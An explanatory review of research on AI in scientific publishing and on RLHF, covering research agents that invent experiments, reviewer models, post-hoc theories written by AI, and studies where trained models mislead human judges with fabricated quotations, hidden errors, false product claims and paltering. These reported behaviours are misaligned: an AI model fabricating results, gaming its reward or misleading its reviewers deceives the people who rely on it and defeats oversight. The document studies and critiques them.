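Miyai and colleagues tried to stop the agent from inventing data by telling it not to and by giving it well-organised summaries of the experiments the system had run. The instruction did little unless the agent also had enough accurate information about the results. Even with both measures, at least two of the three papers they selected for release described additional experiments that had never taken place.

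The researchers found the fabrications by comparing the papers with the code and result files. A referee who had only the text could easily have missed them, because they were in the ablations and analysis, not in the main results.

The full instruction forbids invented data but encourages presentation-only revision. The agent should first try to present a missing experiment as a strength or a deliberate choice, and should say that it is outside the study's scope only as a last resort. With the memory module, an agent following these rules would argue that the extra week of training was a deliberate choice before it acknowledged that the control was missing. The model that gives feedback on drafts has separate instructions. It should check claims against the results, but its section-by-section suggestions should help make claims more compelling instead of flagging them as overstated.

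Miyai and colleagues say that review scores alone are insufficient. They generated six papers from each starting paper, and an author who knew the field selected the best. In one group, an AI reviewer called DeepReviewer gave the selected paper a 6 and two others 6.25 and 6.50. The two higher-scoring papers contained more false numbers and claims, so choosing by score would have meant picking a less accurate paper.

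Miyai and colleagues recommend developing AI reviewers that can examine code and data as well as the manuscript. Such reviewers should catch many invented experiments, because no results file would support them. They may miss an experiment that ran but was badly designed. In one project, the system had to distinguish images of known categories from images of unknown ones. The test code processed the two kinds in separate batches, and the coding agent adjusted each image's score using statistics from its batch. The adjustment therefore depended on which kind of image the batch contained, so the improvement in performance was false. The numbers in the results files would still have matched those in a paper. Miyai and colleagues recognised the mistake because they knew how researchers in the field run this test.

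### Learning from criticisms that authors accept

In *GOODPOINT*, Mun, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write reviewers' criticisms rather than answer them. They collected reviews of about 19,000 ICLR papers and the authors' replies. GPT-4.1 split each discussion into individual comments and labelled whether the authors agreed with each one and what they promised to do about it. A comment counted as successful if the authors agreed and said they would revise the paper or leave the matter for future work.

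The researchers first trained Qwen3-8B on successful comments, then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of outputs to favour the better one. In some pairs, the better set contained more comments that authors had accepted. In others, the worse version was a good comment that an AI had rewritten to be generic, vague, inaccurate, trivial or rude.

GoodPoint raised the predicted success rate from 8.0% to 14.7%, though the much larger GPT-5.2 reached 45.8%. These rates combine another model's predictions of how authors would respond with a quality filter. When tested on 1,000 real comments, that model correctly predicted whether authors agreed 71.7% of the time. Authors had agreed with 864 of the comments, so a program that always answered "agreed" would have been right 86.4% of the time. Such a program would be useless for comparing feedback models, but its higher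 accuracy is a reason to treat the predicted rates with caution.

Mun and colleagues also asked 13 authors to judge AI feedback on their own papers. The authors considered 58.1% of GoodPoint's comments valid, compared with 41.5% for the untrained model and 72.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. With only about 60 comments per model, the difference between GoodPoint and the untrained model was not statistically significant. GoodPoint did, however, score significantly higher than the untrained model on specificity and helpfulness.

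### Whose approval is the better signal?

An author's acceptance of a criticism is probably better evidence of who is right than a referee's satisfaction with a reply. The author knows the work and has the data, whereas the referee may have only the paper and the reply. Authors also have a reason not to agree, since they would be admitting a fault and may have to fix it, so an author who admits that a control is missing is usually telling the truth.

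But the label depends on how the authors respond, so the same missing-control criticism can count as a success or a failure across the three replies. If the authors agree to run the control or to narrow their claim, the criticism counts as a success. If they argue it away, it counts as a failure, and GoodPoint is trained to avoid comments like it. If they call the control a valuable idea for future work, the criticism counts as a success, even though the paper still claims that the module made the difference.

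Authors also have reasons to be agreeable during a rebuttal, as Mun and colleagues acknowledge. Promising to clarify some notation takes little effort and may please the referee, while accepting that the main result has another explanation could get the paper rejected. Suppose 95% of authors accept a comment about notation and 40% accept one about a missing control. A model trained only on acceptance would learn to write about notation. The deliberately trivial comments in GoodPoint's training pairs should counteract this, as should the filter in its evaluation, which checks whether comments deal with important issues. The researchers also suspect that their predictor sometimes accepts generic comments too readily.

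A second check measured how often the model's comments matched ones that several referees had made and the authors had accepted. The version trained only on successful comments did better than the version with preference training, by 0.108 to 0.087 on a measure that combines precision and coverage. On predicted success, the version with preference training did better, by 14.7% to 9.2%. Agreement between referees makes a comment less likely to reflect one person's whim, but several referees can all overlook the same missing control.

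Rebuttal tools could make authors' replies less informative. If systems like RebuttalAgent decide which points to concede, a model trained on those replies will learn partly from the systems' tactics. The 13 authors in the human study had less reason to be tactical, since no referee was deciding on their papers, so their judgements are probably more reliable than replies from a real rebuttal. They could still be wrong, because an author who didn't see the need for a control when designing the experiment may not see it when somebody points it out.

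Mun and colleagues suggest that future work could use expert audits or look at the revisions authors make. An expert could recognise a good criticism that the authors had rejected, and a record of revisions would show whether authors ran the control they had promised.

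## Polished writing and after-the-fact theory in research papers

At most journals and conferences, people still decide which papers to publish. Referees usually can't repeat the research, so many have treated good writing as a rough sign of good science. A team that explains its findings precisely has probably thought about them carefully. Good writing is a less useful sign if an AI model can write a precise explanation for anyone.

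### Complex writing and publication

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for this change in 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online, usually before peer review. They date from January 2018 to June 2024 and come from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly the social sciences and law).

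The researchers had to infer who had used AI. They took abstracts written before 2023, had GPT-3.5 rewrite them, and compared how often each word appeared in the two sets. They classified a later paper as AI-assisted if the words in its abstract looked enough like those in the rewritten set. They treated an author as an AI user from the first such paper onwards.

After that first paper, authors posted 36.2% more papers on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN than similar authors whom the method had not flagged.

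To study quality, the researchers measured the complexity of the writing by sentence length and syllables per word, then checked whether each preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers, whose writing was more complex on average. The researchers found the same reversal in all three archives, and also when they measured promotional language instead of complexity. It also appeared in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to the ICLR conference in 2024, a set that includes the rejected papers.

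Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-generated language often disguises weak research. Their results support the narrower claim that complex writing no longer indicates quality as it used to. The results don't show that the language hides weak research from referees, because the AI-assisted papers with the most complex prose did worse in review. Referees may have recognized the weak research despite the prose, or may have disliked the prose itself.

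### Why the pattern is hard to interpret

The study measures quality by publication, but publication depends on referees accepting a paper, so it can't show whether AI led them to accept more wrong papers. Repeating a sample of the experiments would help determine this.

Authors also chose whether to use AI. If those with weak results relied on it most, their papers would have the most complex prose and the lowest publication rates, even if AI had no effect on their chances. The reversal remained after the researchers adjusted for each paper's field and month of posting, but those adjustments don't account for the strength of the results.

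The increase in output has a similar problem. An author who posts many papers gives the detector many chances to flag one. If it wrongly flagged 5% of human-written abstracts (an invented figure), an author with one paper would have a 5% chance of being labelled an AI user, and an author with ten would have about a 40% chance. Some of the apparent increase may therefore come from productive authors being wrongly labelled as AI users. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their study does not establish cause and effect.

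They also ran their detector only on abstracts. It couldn't identify which co-author had used AI, and it almost certainly missed people who edited the AI's text heavily. The data end before the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. A later study, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), covers the full text of about 2.5 million papers up to 2025.

### Help for people writing in a second language

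A sound paper in awkward English may get a worse review than it deserves. If AI fixes the English, reviewers accept more sound papers, and nobody is misled about the science. This is probably the best argument for letting researchers use AI to write.

Output rose most among researchers who were likely to need this help. On bioRxiv, it rose by 89.3% for authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia, compared with 40.0% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. On SSRN, the increases were 88.9% and 46.2%. Names and addresses are crude evidence of first language, but we would expect this pattern if writing in English had been holding people back.

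Kusumegi and colleagues counted the papers these researchers posted, not how many sound papers referees had been rejecting for their English. More output could mean more sound papers, more weak ones or both. Even so, some good work probably now gets a fairer reading.

AI may also help researchers find relevant work. Authors cited 11.9% more books after they started using AI, and the papers they cited were newer. That would improve the research itself if the authors read what they cited.

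Referees lose writing quality as a signal they used to judge all authors. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that referees will rely on an author's reputation and university instead, which could undo some of the benefit of AI for researchers outside the best-known institutions.

### Looking past the sentences

If polished sentences no longer reveal much about a paper's quality, referees could look at how its parts fit together. *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines "scientific slop" as repeated failures to connect the steps of a paper's reasoning, and measures six such failures.

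To test the measures, they collected 390 papers written mainly or wholly by AI and paired each with an accepted human paper, on the same research problem where possible. They then checked how often the AI paper scored worse on each measure, counting ties as half.

| Measure | What counts as a fault | AI paper scored worse |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-section references | No other section mentions a given section, table or figure | 90.5% |
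| Figure exposition | A diagram of the method contains material that isn't needed to show the method | 80.9% |
| Citation isolation | A sentence cites earlier work without relating it to any other work | 79.3% |
| Evidence gap | The paper has a table of results but no concrete example | 76.4% |
| Macro redundancy | At least half of a sentence repeats an earlier section | 72.3% |
| Argument graph | A key claim in the introduction comes before the context that supports it | 58.6% |

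A score combining all six measures identified the AI paper in 85.9% of pairs, compared with 68.7% for Binoculars, the best of the ordinary AI-text detectors in the test. The measure of cross-section references did better alone than the combined score.

The comparison doesn't fully separate AI authorship from quality. Leading journals or conferences had accepted every human paper, whereas 199 of the 390 AI papers were rejected submissions to Agents4Science, the conference for AI-written research. A measure that detected weak papers, whoever wrote them, would also do well on these pairs.

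Oh and colleagues' second test suggests that their measures pick up weaknesses in human work. They applied the combined score to 1,177 human-written ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 and converted it into a probability that AI had written the paper. The average probability fell from 26% for papers that referees had rated 2 to 12% for papers rated 9. In every year, rejected papers tended to look more AI-like than accepted ones. Most of those papers were written before ChatGPT existed, so their referees can't have been reacting to AI. Among 691 submissions to ICLR 2026, worse slop scores also went with lower ratings for soundness, contribution and presentation.

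These findings link the measures to referees' opinions, and a proof remains valid even if no other section mentions it. The measures may work because careful researchers tend to do better science and also to connect their sections. If so, an author who adds the connections afterwards will improve the score without improving the science.

Oh and colleagues saw this happen when they gave an AI editor the definition and location of each fault. The editor deleted a repeated sentence along with four citations. It added references to three sections, three tables and two figures throughout one conclusion, most of which only showed readers where to look. Another paper had no concrete example, so the editor invented one about a falling rubber ball, even though its instructions prohibited fabrication. That paper's evidence-gap score went from the worst possible to the best possible.

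The researchers' own system adds a second model that compares every edit with the original paper, its code and its result files, and reverses any edits they don't support. After three rounds, the papers' remaining distance from human papers on the six measures was 63% smaller than with the best general-purpose revision method. Part of this gain probably comes from the scoring, because a paper that shows no individual cases receives only half the evidence-gap penalty if the omission is disclosed. The disclosure is honest and useful to a referee, but readers still have no example to inspect.

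### Several theories for one result

AI can also supply a paper's theory. Many finance researchers look for return predictors, figures from company accounts that indicate which shares will do well. Referees and editors often want an economic explanation of why a predictor works. *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (Novy-Marx and Velikov, 2025) showed how easily AI can write this explanation after researchers have found the predictor.

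The researchers began with 31,460 possible predictors, made by combining items from company accounts. Removing duplicates and those with too little data left 17,074. Of these, 7,102 passed a first test at the 5% significance level, compared with about 850 expected by chance alone. Stricter tests reduced the number to 640, and controlling for six known influences on share returns reduced it to 183. A final comparison with closely related predictors left 96.

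An AI model then gave each predictor a name. The ratio of a company's current assets to a measure of its earnings became "Operating Liquidity Margin". A second model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote three complete papers about each predictor, each with a different theory. Its instructions were to develop the hypothesis step by step, citing established theory, before summarising the results. This produced 288 papers, at less than a minute per paper. The version published in March 2026, *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, has 95 predictors. Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 wrote four papers about each, or 380 in all.

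Novy-Marx and Velikov specified three of the four kinds of theory and left the fourth open. In the first, information spreads slowly among investors, so prices take time to catch up. The second relates returns to companies' production decisions, and the third relates them to the risk that an investment will do badly just when people have to cut their spending.

Suppose the result is that companies with a high ratio earn higher returns. Theory A is that investors are slow to notice good news in the ratio, and theory B is that these shares are riskier, so investors demand a reward for holding them. Bayes' theorem shows how the result should change the odds between the two:

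P(A | result) / P(B | result) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(result | A) / P(result | B)]

Claude wrote each theory to lead to the result. If both theories make the result about equally probable, the last fraction is close to 1 and the odds barely change. The result may count against a third theory that predicts lower returns, but it can't help a referee choose between A and B.

A theory written this way also gives no reason to think the pattern is real and not a fluke. If the ratio had predicted lower returns, Claude could presumably have explained that too, so in Mayo's terms the theory has passed no test.

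The theory makes the paper easier to defend, because a referee who asks why the ratio should predict returns now gets a reasoned answer with citations. But the four papers about each predictor all present the same evidence. If their theories are all different and only one can be the main explanation, at least 285 of the 380 papers give the wrong one.

Published research has a similar problem. Novy-Marx and Velikov cite a study by Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, which found that predictors keep only about half their power outside the data in which researchers found them, whether they come from peer-reviewed papers or from data mining. If referees and theories were good at picking out real patterns, the peer-reviewed predictors should have kept more of their power. However, investors may have weakened those predictors by trading on them after publication, which would hide some of the advantage.

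### What Novy-Marx and Velikov wanted to show

The two researchers present their project as both a demonstration of how efficient AI can make research and a warning. They named their fictional author "I. M. Harking" after HARKing, the practice of hypothesising after the results are known. Researchers were HARKing long before AI, but Velikov says AI changes the scale at which it can happen.

Novy-Marx and Velikov don't think a theory is worthless just because it came after the result it explains. They give the example of Isaac Newton, who according to legend thought of gravity after seeing an apple fall. His theory went on to explain the tides and the motion of the planets. Novy-Marx and Velikov therefore want referees to judge an economic theory partly by the new predictions it makes.

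The theory about slow information could meet this standard. It might predict that the ratio works best for small companies, which fewer analysts follow. A researcher could write down this prediction and then test it on data that nobody had used to find the predictor. If the ratio worked no better for small companies, that would count against the theory.

Novy-Marx and Velikov also stress that they used established statistical methods to find the predictors, so readers should doubt the interpretations most. Some of the AI's citations were to papers that don't exist. In their 2025 working paper, they don't report sending any of the AI-generated papers to referees or asking experts to tell them from human ones. Their work shows that AI can produce theories with very little effort, but not how often journals would accept them.

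Referees are partly responsible for the demand for after-the-fact theory. Novy-Marx and Velikov point out that referees often insist on an economic story even when other researchers would be better placed to supply one. A journal that published a well-tested pattern without an explanation would give authors less reason to invent one.

### A conference asks authors to explain their work

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 in response to AI. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. The organisers call the new rules experiments:

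- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Authors must give their names, whereas many conferences hide them from referees.
- The organisers post every submission publicly.
- An author must record a video explaining the paper.
- Authors and referees may use AI but should disclose how.

The limit of five papers per person is meant to control the number of submissions. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years and expected between 1,200 and 1,600 this time. The public list has 1,665. The total might have been higher without the limit, but the limit still allows a lot of papers if AI brings in many new authors.

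Publishing the submissions is the change most likely to expose mistakes, because any expert can then read them, and rivals have a reason to. It also lets referees give a paper to an AI model without breaching confidentiality. Naming the authors makes them answerable for errors but also makes it easier for referees to rely on reputation, as Kusumegi and colleagues fear.

Referees could use AI disclosures to decide which parts of a paper to check first. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) wants every journal and conference in the mathematical sciences to require detailed disclosure.

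STOC has asked authors for videos of talks since 2020, but the new videos are for referees. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, an author must appear on screen and explain the problem, the main results and the ideas behind the proofs, usually in 20 to 30 minutes. AI may help make the slides and organise the talk but may not present it. Referees don't have to watch the videos. Viewing each one once would take about 690 hours in total, or seven hours for each of the 99 members of the programme committee.

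A video can show that at least one author can explain the work coherently. This would probably catch someone who had submitted an AI's proof without studying it. It also serves one of STOC's stated aims, avoiding talks by people who can't answer basic questions about their own papers.

The video can't show that a proof is correct, so referees still have to check the mathematics. An author may understand and clearly explain an argument that contains a mistake, and a finance researcher could learn to present any of Claude's four theories equally well. STOC accepts this to some extent, since the paper must contain every proof and the video isn't allowed to correct an error or fill a gap.

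The video could also lead referees to reject correct work. The instructions allow them to turn down a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits. An AI may find a valid proof that the paper's human authors explain badly, and some people understand their work well but are bad at presenting it. STOC's *Call for Papers* also gives substantial weight to writing quality. Clear writing helps referees find mistakes, but any author can now get it from AI.

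A recording is easier to prepare than a conversation because an author can read from an AI-written script and start again after every stumble. Novy-Marx and Velikov count research seminars among the safeguards in finance because the audience can ask detailed questions about the theory and the design of the study. A short live interview would let STOC's referees do the same, though authors could rehearse for it with AI, as Katyal did for the Supreme Court.

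## A disputed experiment on training models with human approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), thousands of human judgments shape how a language model writes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this training with human judges and found that it made wrong answers more convincing without making the models more accurate. The paper appeared at ICLR in 2025, and that December three researchers who had meant to build on it published a re-examination, arguing that faults in the original training probably caused much of the effect.

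### The two tasks

In the reading task, a model chose between the right answer to a question about a long passage and the most tempting wrong one, then wrote an argument for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had established the right answers. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. Each problem came with an average of 34 tests, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

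Wen and colleagues first trained small models to imitate good examples, using Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming. They then ran three RLHF experiments, each with a different reward:

- A task-specific reward model for reading imitated people's ratings of answers and arguments from an earlier study.
- A general reward model for reading imitated the choices of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers.
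- In the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

The researchers had watched people check programs and found that they wrote only 2.4 simple tests on average, so the rule for programs may be less crude than it looks. Its results correlated at 0.59 with human judges' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one judge and another.

Human judges then assessed outputs from before and after RLHF, without knowing which were which. In the reading task, 35 freelancers had access to the passage but only three minutes per question, so they could check only parts of the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

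### What changed after training

| Experiment | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column shows the false acceptance rate. The paper's abstract gives its increase as 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers rose by more than half in the first experiment.

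Wen and colleagues calculated this rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The reading task had only two possible answers, so the model had picked the same wrong one both times. The judges were therefore assessing the same false claim with a different argument, which separates defensibility from correctness about as well as the mock trials did.

Accuracy hardly changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the result, gives the change as −1.8 points for the general reward model. The approval rate includes all accepted answers, and the error rate includes wrong answers accepted and correct answers rejected. Their sum equals the share of correct answers plus twice the share of answers that are wrong but accepted. The share of wrong but accepted answers therefore rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2, or 9.3 points, which means that almost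 all of the 9.4 extra approvals per 100 answers went to wrong answers.

The task-specific result may be worse. If accuracy stayed the same there, the same calculation gives 10.8 more accepted wrong answers per 100 and 4.8 fewer accepted correct ones, so judges would have become worse at recognising both correct and wrong answers.

The judges put in no less effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes per reading question both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs written after training. Depending on the experiment, 71% to 90% of them made more errors after training. But the programming result comes from only ten judges, and the rise in their error rate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

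Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding correctness itself. Accuracy went up, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and false acceptance increased far less than when they rewarded human approval. In the reading task, this version had learned to pick right answers but not to explain them, and judges often said they were unsure.

### How the outputs misled judges

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but RLHF made the inventions more convincing. On a question about how redirecting money to open-access journals would affect publishing, the earlier version gave a loose argument for the wrong answer. The later version produced what looked like quotations from economic studies, with dates and sums of money, and a judge agreed with it because of the statistics. The later version also picked out real fragments of a passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. It was more consistent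 than the earlier version, which sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

Wrong programs written before RLHF usually failed the first test a judge tried. After RLHF, some wrong programs passed all three to five tests a judge tried but still failed most of the official ones. In one case, the program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the official tests and the one written after passed 26.8%, but the judge caught only the earlier program's mistake, because its clear structure made the mistake easy to find. Programs written after RLHF had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so judges gave up reading them and relied on tests. Like the bus-lane analyst's forty-page appendix, the code made checking harder, though nobody had intended it to.

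The researchers also tried an automatic detector that examines a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at detecting faulty programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance in this experiment. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) interprets near-chance results like this as a detector failing to transfer between tasks. Such results don't show that the model has no internal sign of fabrication.

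### The re-examination

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) first reran the reading experiment with the general reward model. As in the original experiment, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell. But their trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Even the starting model that Wen and colleagues had released chose B 88.5% of the time. These results made them suspicious, so they checked the code.

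In both reading experiments, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the passage, so it could not check whether a quotation was real.

The model being trained was also given very little of the passage. The code cut the passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, although Llama 2 can process 4,096. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each shortened passage still contained enough to answer the question, and for about 86 to 88% of questions it judged that the passage did not. On those questions, a model can mostly only guess the answer, so a higher score has to come from its argument.

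The programming task had a milder version of the problem. A 384-token limit cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. The programs had the same limit, which may have encouraged dense code and could explain some of the tangled logic. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits accounted for most of its result.

For the reading task, they gave the whole passage to both the reward model and the model in training, and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can process much longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions so that it would check the evidence.

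| Run | Access to the passage | Model | Accuracy before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | None for the reward model, a fragment for the trained model | Llama 2 | About 52% → 50% |
| Corrected experiment | Full for both | Llama 3.1, new instructions | 49% → 72% |
| Partly corrected | As in the original | Llama 3.1, new instructions | Stayed close to guessing |

In the corrected experiment, reward and accuracy rose together. Accuracy rose above 70% with the full passage and stayed near 50% without it, which is strong evidence that the missing text mattered.

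The last row is less clear. Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as reward going up while accuracy goes down. By that definition, it had already disappeared in the partly corrected run, before anyone restored the missing passages. The new model or the new instructions must therefore have stopped the fall in accuracy, which undercuts their statement that the missing text was entirely responsible. But reward apparently still rose in that run while accuracy barely moved. Wen and colleagues had originally reported the same pattern of higher approval without higher accuracy.

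The re-examination covers one of the three experiments. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, and the team had a small academic budget. No human judges took part, so nobody knows whether people would find the corrected model's remaining wrong answers harder to reject. About 28% of its answers were still wrong, and a model can become more accurate overall while also becoming more persuasive when it is wrong. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback can reward misleading answers. They doubt that the original experiment shows how often this happens in normal practice, and think the effects it reported are probably much too large.

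### The original team's reply

The original team replied that the weak reward was part of the design. They wanted to know what happens when supervision is flawed, so they built a small example of it, much as a biologist studies a disease in mice. They had not told the models to deceive, or trained them on deceptive examples, or rewarded them for deceiving people. In their view, a reward that a model can exploit does not make the deception intentional. They added that people with little time can't check long documents either, and that developers with less computing power than the largest companies commonly shorten inputs.

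This is a fair answer to the charge that the team had engineered the result, but a less convincing defence of the paper's claim to have used a standard RLHF process. The human judges had three minutes with the passage and the reward model had no passage at all, so the reward model was a weaker reviewer than the people it stood in for. In the earlier studies the team cited as precedents, judges also lacked the full text, but some had other help, such as an opposing debater or a tool that verified quotations.

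Chandna and colleagues say the paper never mentions the missing information. An appendix table does list the reward model's inputs, and the passage is not among them. But the table also omits the passage from the trained model's inputs, even though that model saw part of it, so few readers would have spotted the problem.

The human results remain valid for these particular models. Judges accepted more wrong answers from the models after the models were trained, even though the judges had the passage and earned more for being right. The dispute is about how often ordinary training would produce models like these. It weakens the programming result less than the question-answering result, because the programming reward came from running the code and the models saw most of the problem descriptions in full.

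### When the reviewer can't see the evidence

Suppose a question asks why a character called Marta sells her boat. The right answer is that she has become afraid of the sea, and the wrong one is that she needs to pay a debt. A model argues for the debt and quotes Marta saying, "The bank wants its money by Friday," a line that does not appear in the story. A reward model that cannot see the story must give this argument the same score as it would if the line were real. Training will then tend to favour invented quotations, because a model can invent a line that supports its answer better than anything in the story.

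A reviewer in this position can reward answers only for being plausible. True answers are often easier to argue for, so plausibility is still some guide to the truth, but it becomes a worse guide as the model learns to make false answers plausible too.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) developed a mathematical theory of the problem, which they call partial observability. The reviewer sees only some of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and rates the model's work by its expected value under that belief. With enough training, RLHF produces the behaviour with the highest average rating, which may not be the behaviour with the highest true value.

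They measure two kinds of mistake. Overestimation is the amount by which the reviewer's rating exceeds the true value, and underestimation is the amount by which it falls short. When one is positive, the other is zero. Both definitions below compare a model's behaviour with a reference, which in their main result is the truly best behaviour.

- **Deceptive inflation** means that average overestimation is higher than under the reference behaviour, and so is the average rating.
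- **Overjustification** means that average underestimation is lower than under the reference behaviour, but so is the true value. The model pays too high a price to prove that it did well.

In their examples, an assistant installs software and the reviewer reads only a log. The numbers here are invented. In the first example, an installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 10 and a failure with a visible error is worth −6, so trying openly is worth 2 on average. The assistant can also hide error messages, which makes failures harder to repair and lowers their value to −7, so hiding is worth 1.5 on average. When a hidden attempt fails, the log is empty. The reviewer thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant never tried, which would be worth 0, and a 20% chance that it hid a failure. The reviewer therefore rates an empty log −1.4, and hiding gets an average rating of 4.3.

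In the second example, the installation always works and is worth 10, but it leaves nothing in the log. The reviewer thinks it equally likely that the assistant skipped the job, and so rates it 5. The assistant can instead print a long log that proves the installation worked. This wastes the reviewer's time and lowers the true value to 8, but the reviewer can see that the job is done and rates it 8.

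| | Truly best behaviour | Value / rating | Behaviour that training favours | Value / rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive inflation | Show errors | 2 / 2 | Hide errors | 1.5 / 4.3 |
| Overjustification | Install quietly | 10 / 5 | Print a long log | 8 / 8 |

Both results depend on how suspicious the reviewer is. In the first example, hiding errors would stop benefiting the assistant if the reviewer thought an empty log had more than about an 86% chance of concealing a failure. But suspicion causes the second problem, because an honest assistant then has to put effort into proving that it did the work. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

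They prove that at least one of these problems must occur if no behaviour is both best-rated and truly best. The average rating minus the average true value always equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. Moving from the truly best behaviour to the best-rated one raises the rating and lowers the true value, so this difference grows, which can happen only if overestimation rises, underestimation falls, or both.

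In the reading experiment, a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and the judge's verdict is the rating. Average overestimation is therefore the share of answers that are wrong but accepted. This share rose by about 9.3 percentage points with the general reward model.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, perfect training and a reviewer with coherent beliefs, and it doesn't predict how large the problem will be. It also doesn't show that hidden information always causes harm, because the best behaviour may also look best to the reviewer. Lang and colleagues found that it can help if the learning algorithm accounts for what the reviewer can't see. In four small simulations, ordinary RLHF never produced the best behaviour, while a version with this change produced it in three. But that version needed an exact description of the reviewer's beliefs, which nobody has for real people.

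### Shopping assistants trained on approval

In the disputed reading experiment, neither the reward model nor the model in training had enough of the passage. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, later separated these two faults by training shopping assistants that could see a table of product features hidden from the customer. A customer who wanted a television with 8K resolution, for example, might have to rely on the assistant to find one. The customer chose whether to buy something and then rated the conversation. The researchers call this RLHF, but during training another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and supplied the ratings. As training went on, satisfaction rose while the real benefit to customers fell until it was negative.

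In a follow-up reported in *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest product. They used equal numbers of cases in which the product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or had no entry for it in the table.

| What the table showed | Assistant claimed the feature before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
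| No entry | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, the table supported about 73% of the assistant's claims that the product had the feature (87.5 / 120.2). Afterwards it supported about 39% (97.8 / 250.2), so a customer who heard "yes" had much less reason to believe it.

The objection about shortened passages doesn't apply to the bottom row, because the assistant could see in its table when a television lacked 8K resolution. Only the reviewer lacked this information, and that was enough for training to reward false claims, at least in small models trained on this one narrow task.

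The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs by asking it multiple-choice questions and recording the probability it gave each answer. They calculated a "Bullshit Index", named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech indifferent to truth. The index is 1 minus the absolute correlation between the model's probabilities and its claims, so it is near 0 when claims follow beliefs and near 1 when the two are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 after training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model mainly became less committed to reporting the facts, rather than more confused about them. Multiple-choice probabilities are only a rough measure of belief, but they are consistent with the claims in the table.

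Paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, became more common after training, and each instance did nearly twice as much harm to customers' choices as before. An adviser who praises a fund's past returns but leaves out its risks is paltering. Paltering is particularly easy to defend because a reviewer who checked every sentence would find no error. However, an AI judge identified the misleading tactics, and people given the same job often disagreed about what counted. The increases were also much smaller in tests outside the shopping task.

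### What people thought afterwards

*RLHS* also includes an experiment with 200 people. Half of the conversations were with an assistant trained on ratings given as soon as a conversation ended, and half were with one trained on ratings given after the simulated customer had found out whether the purchase met the requirement. The second method gives the reviewer some of the missing evidence before the rating.

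| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People's rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer either assistant. The study shows that real people can be equally satisfied with good and bad advice until they learn how things turned out. It can't show how much training on immediate ratings had raised approval, because no participants used an untrained assistant.

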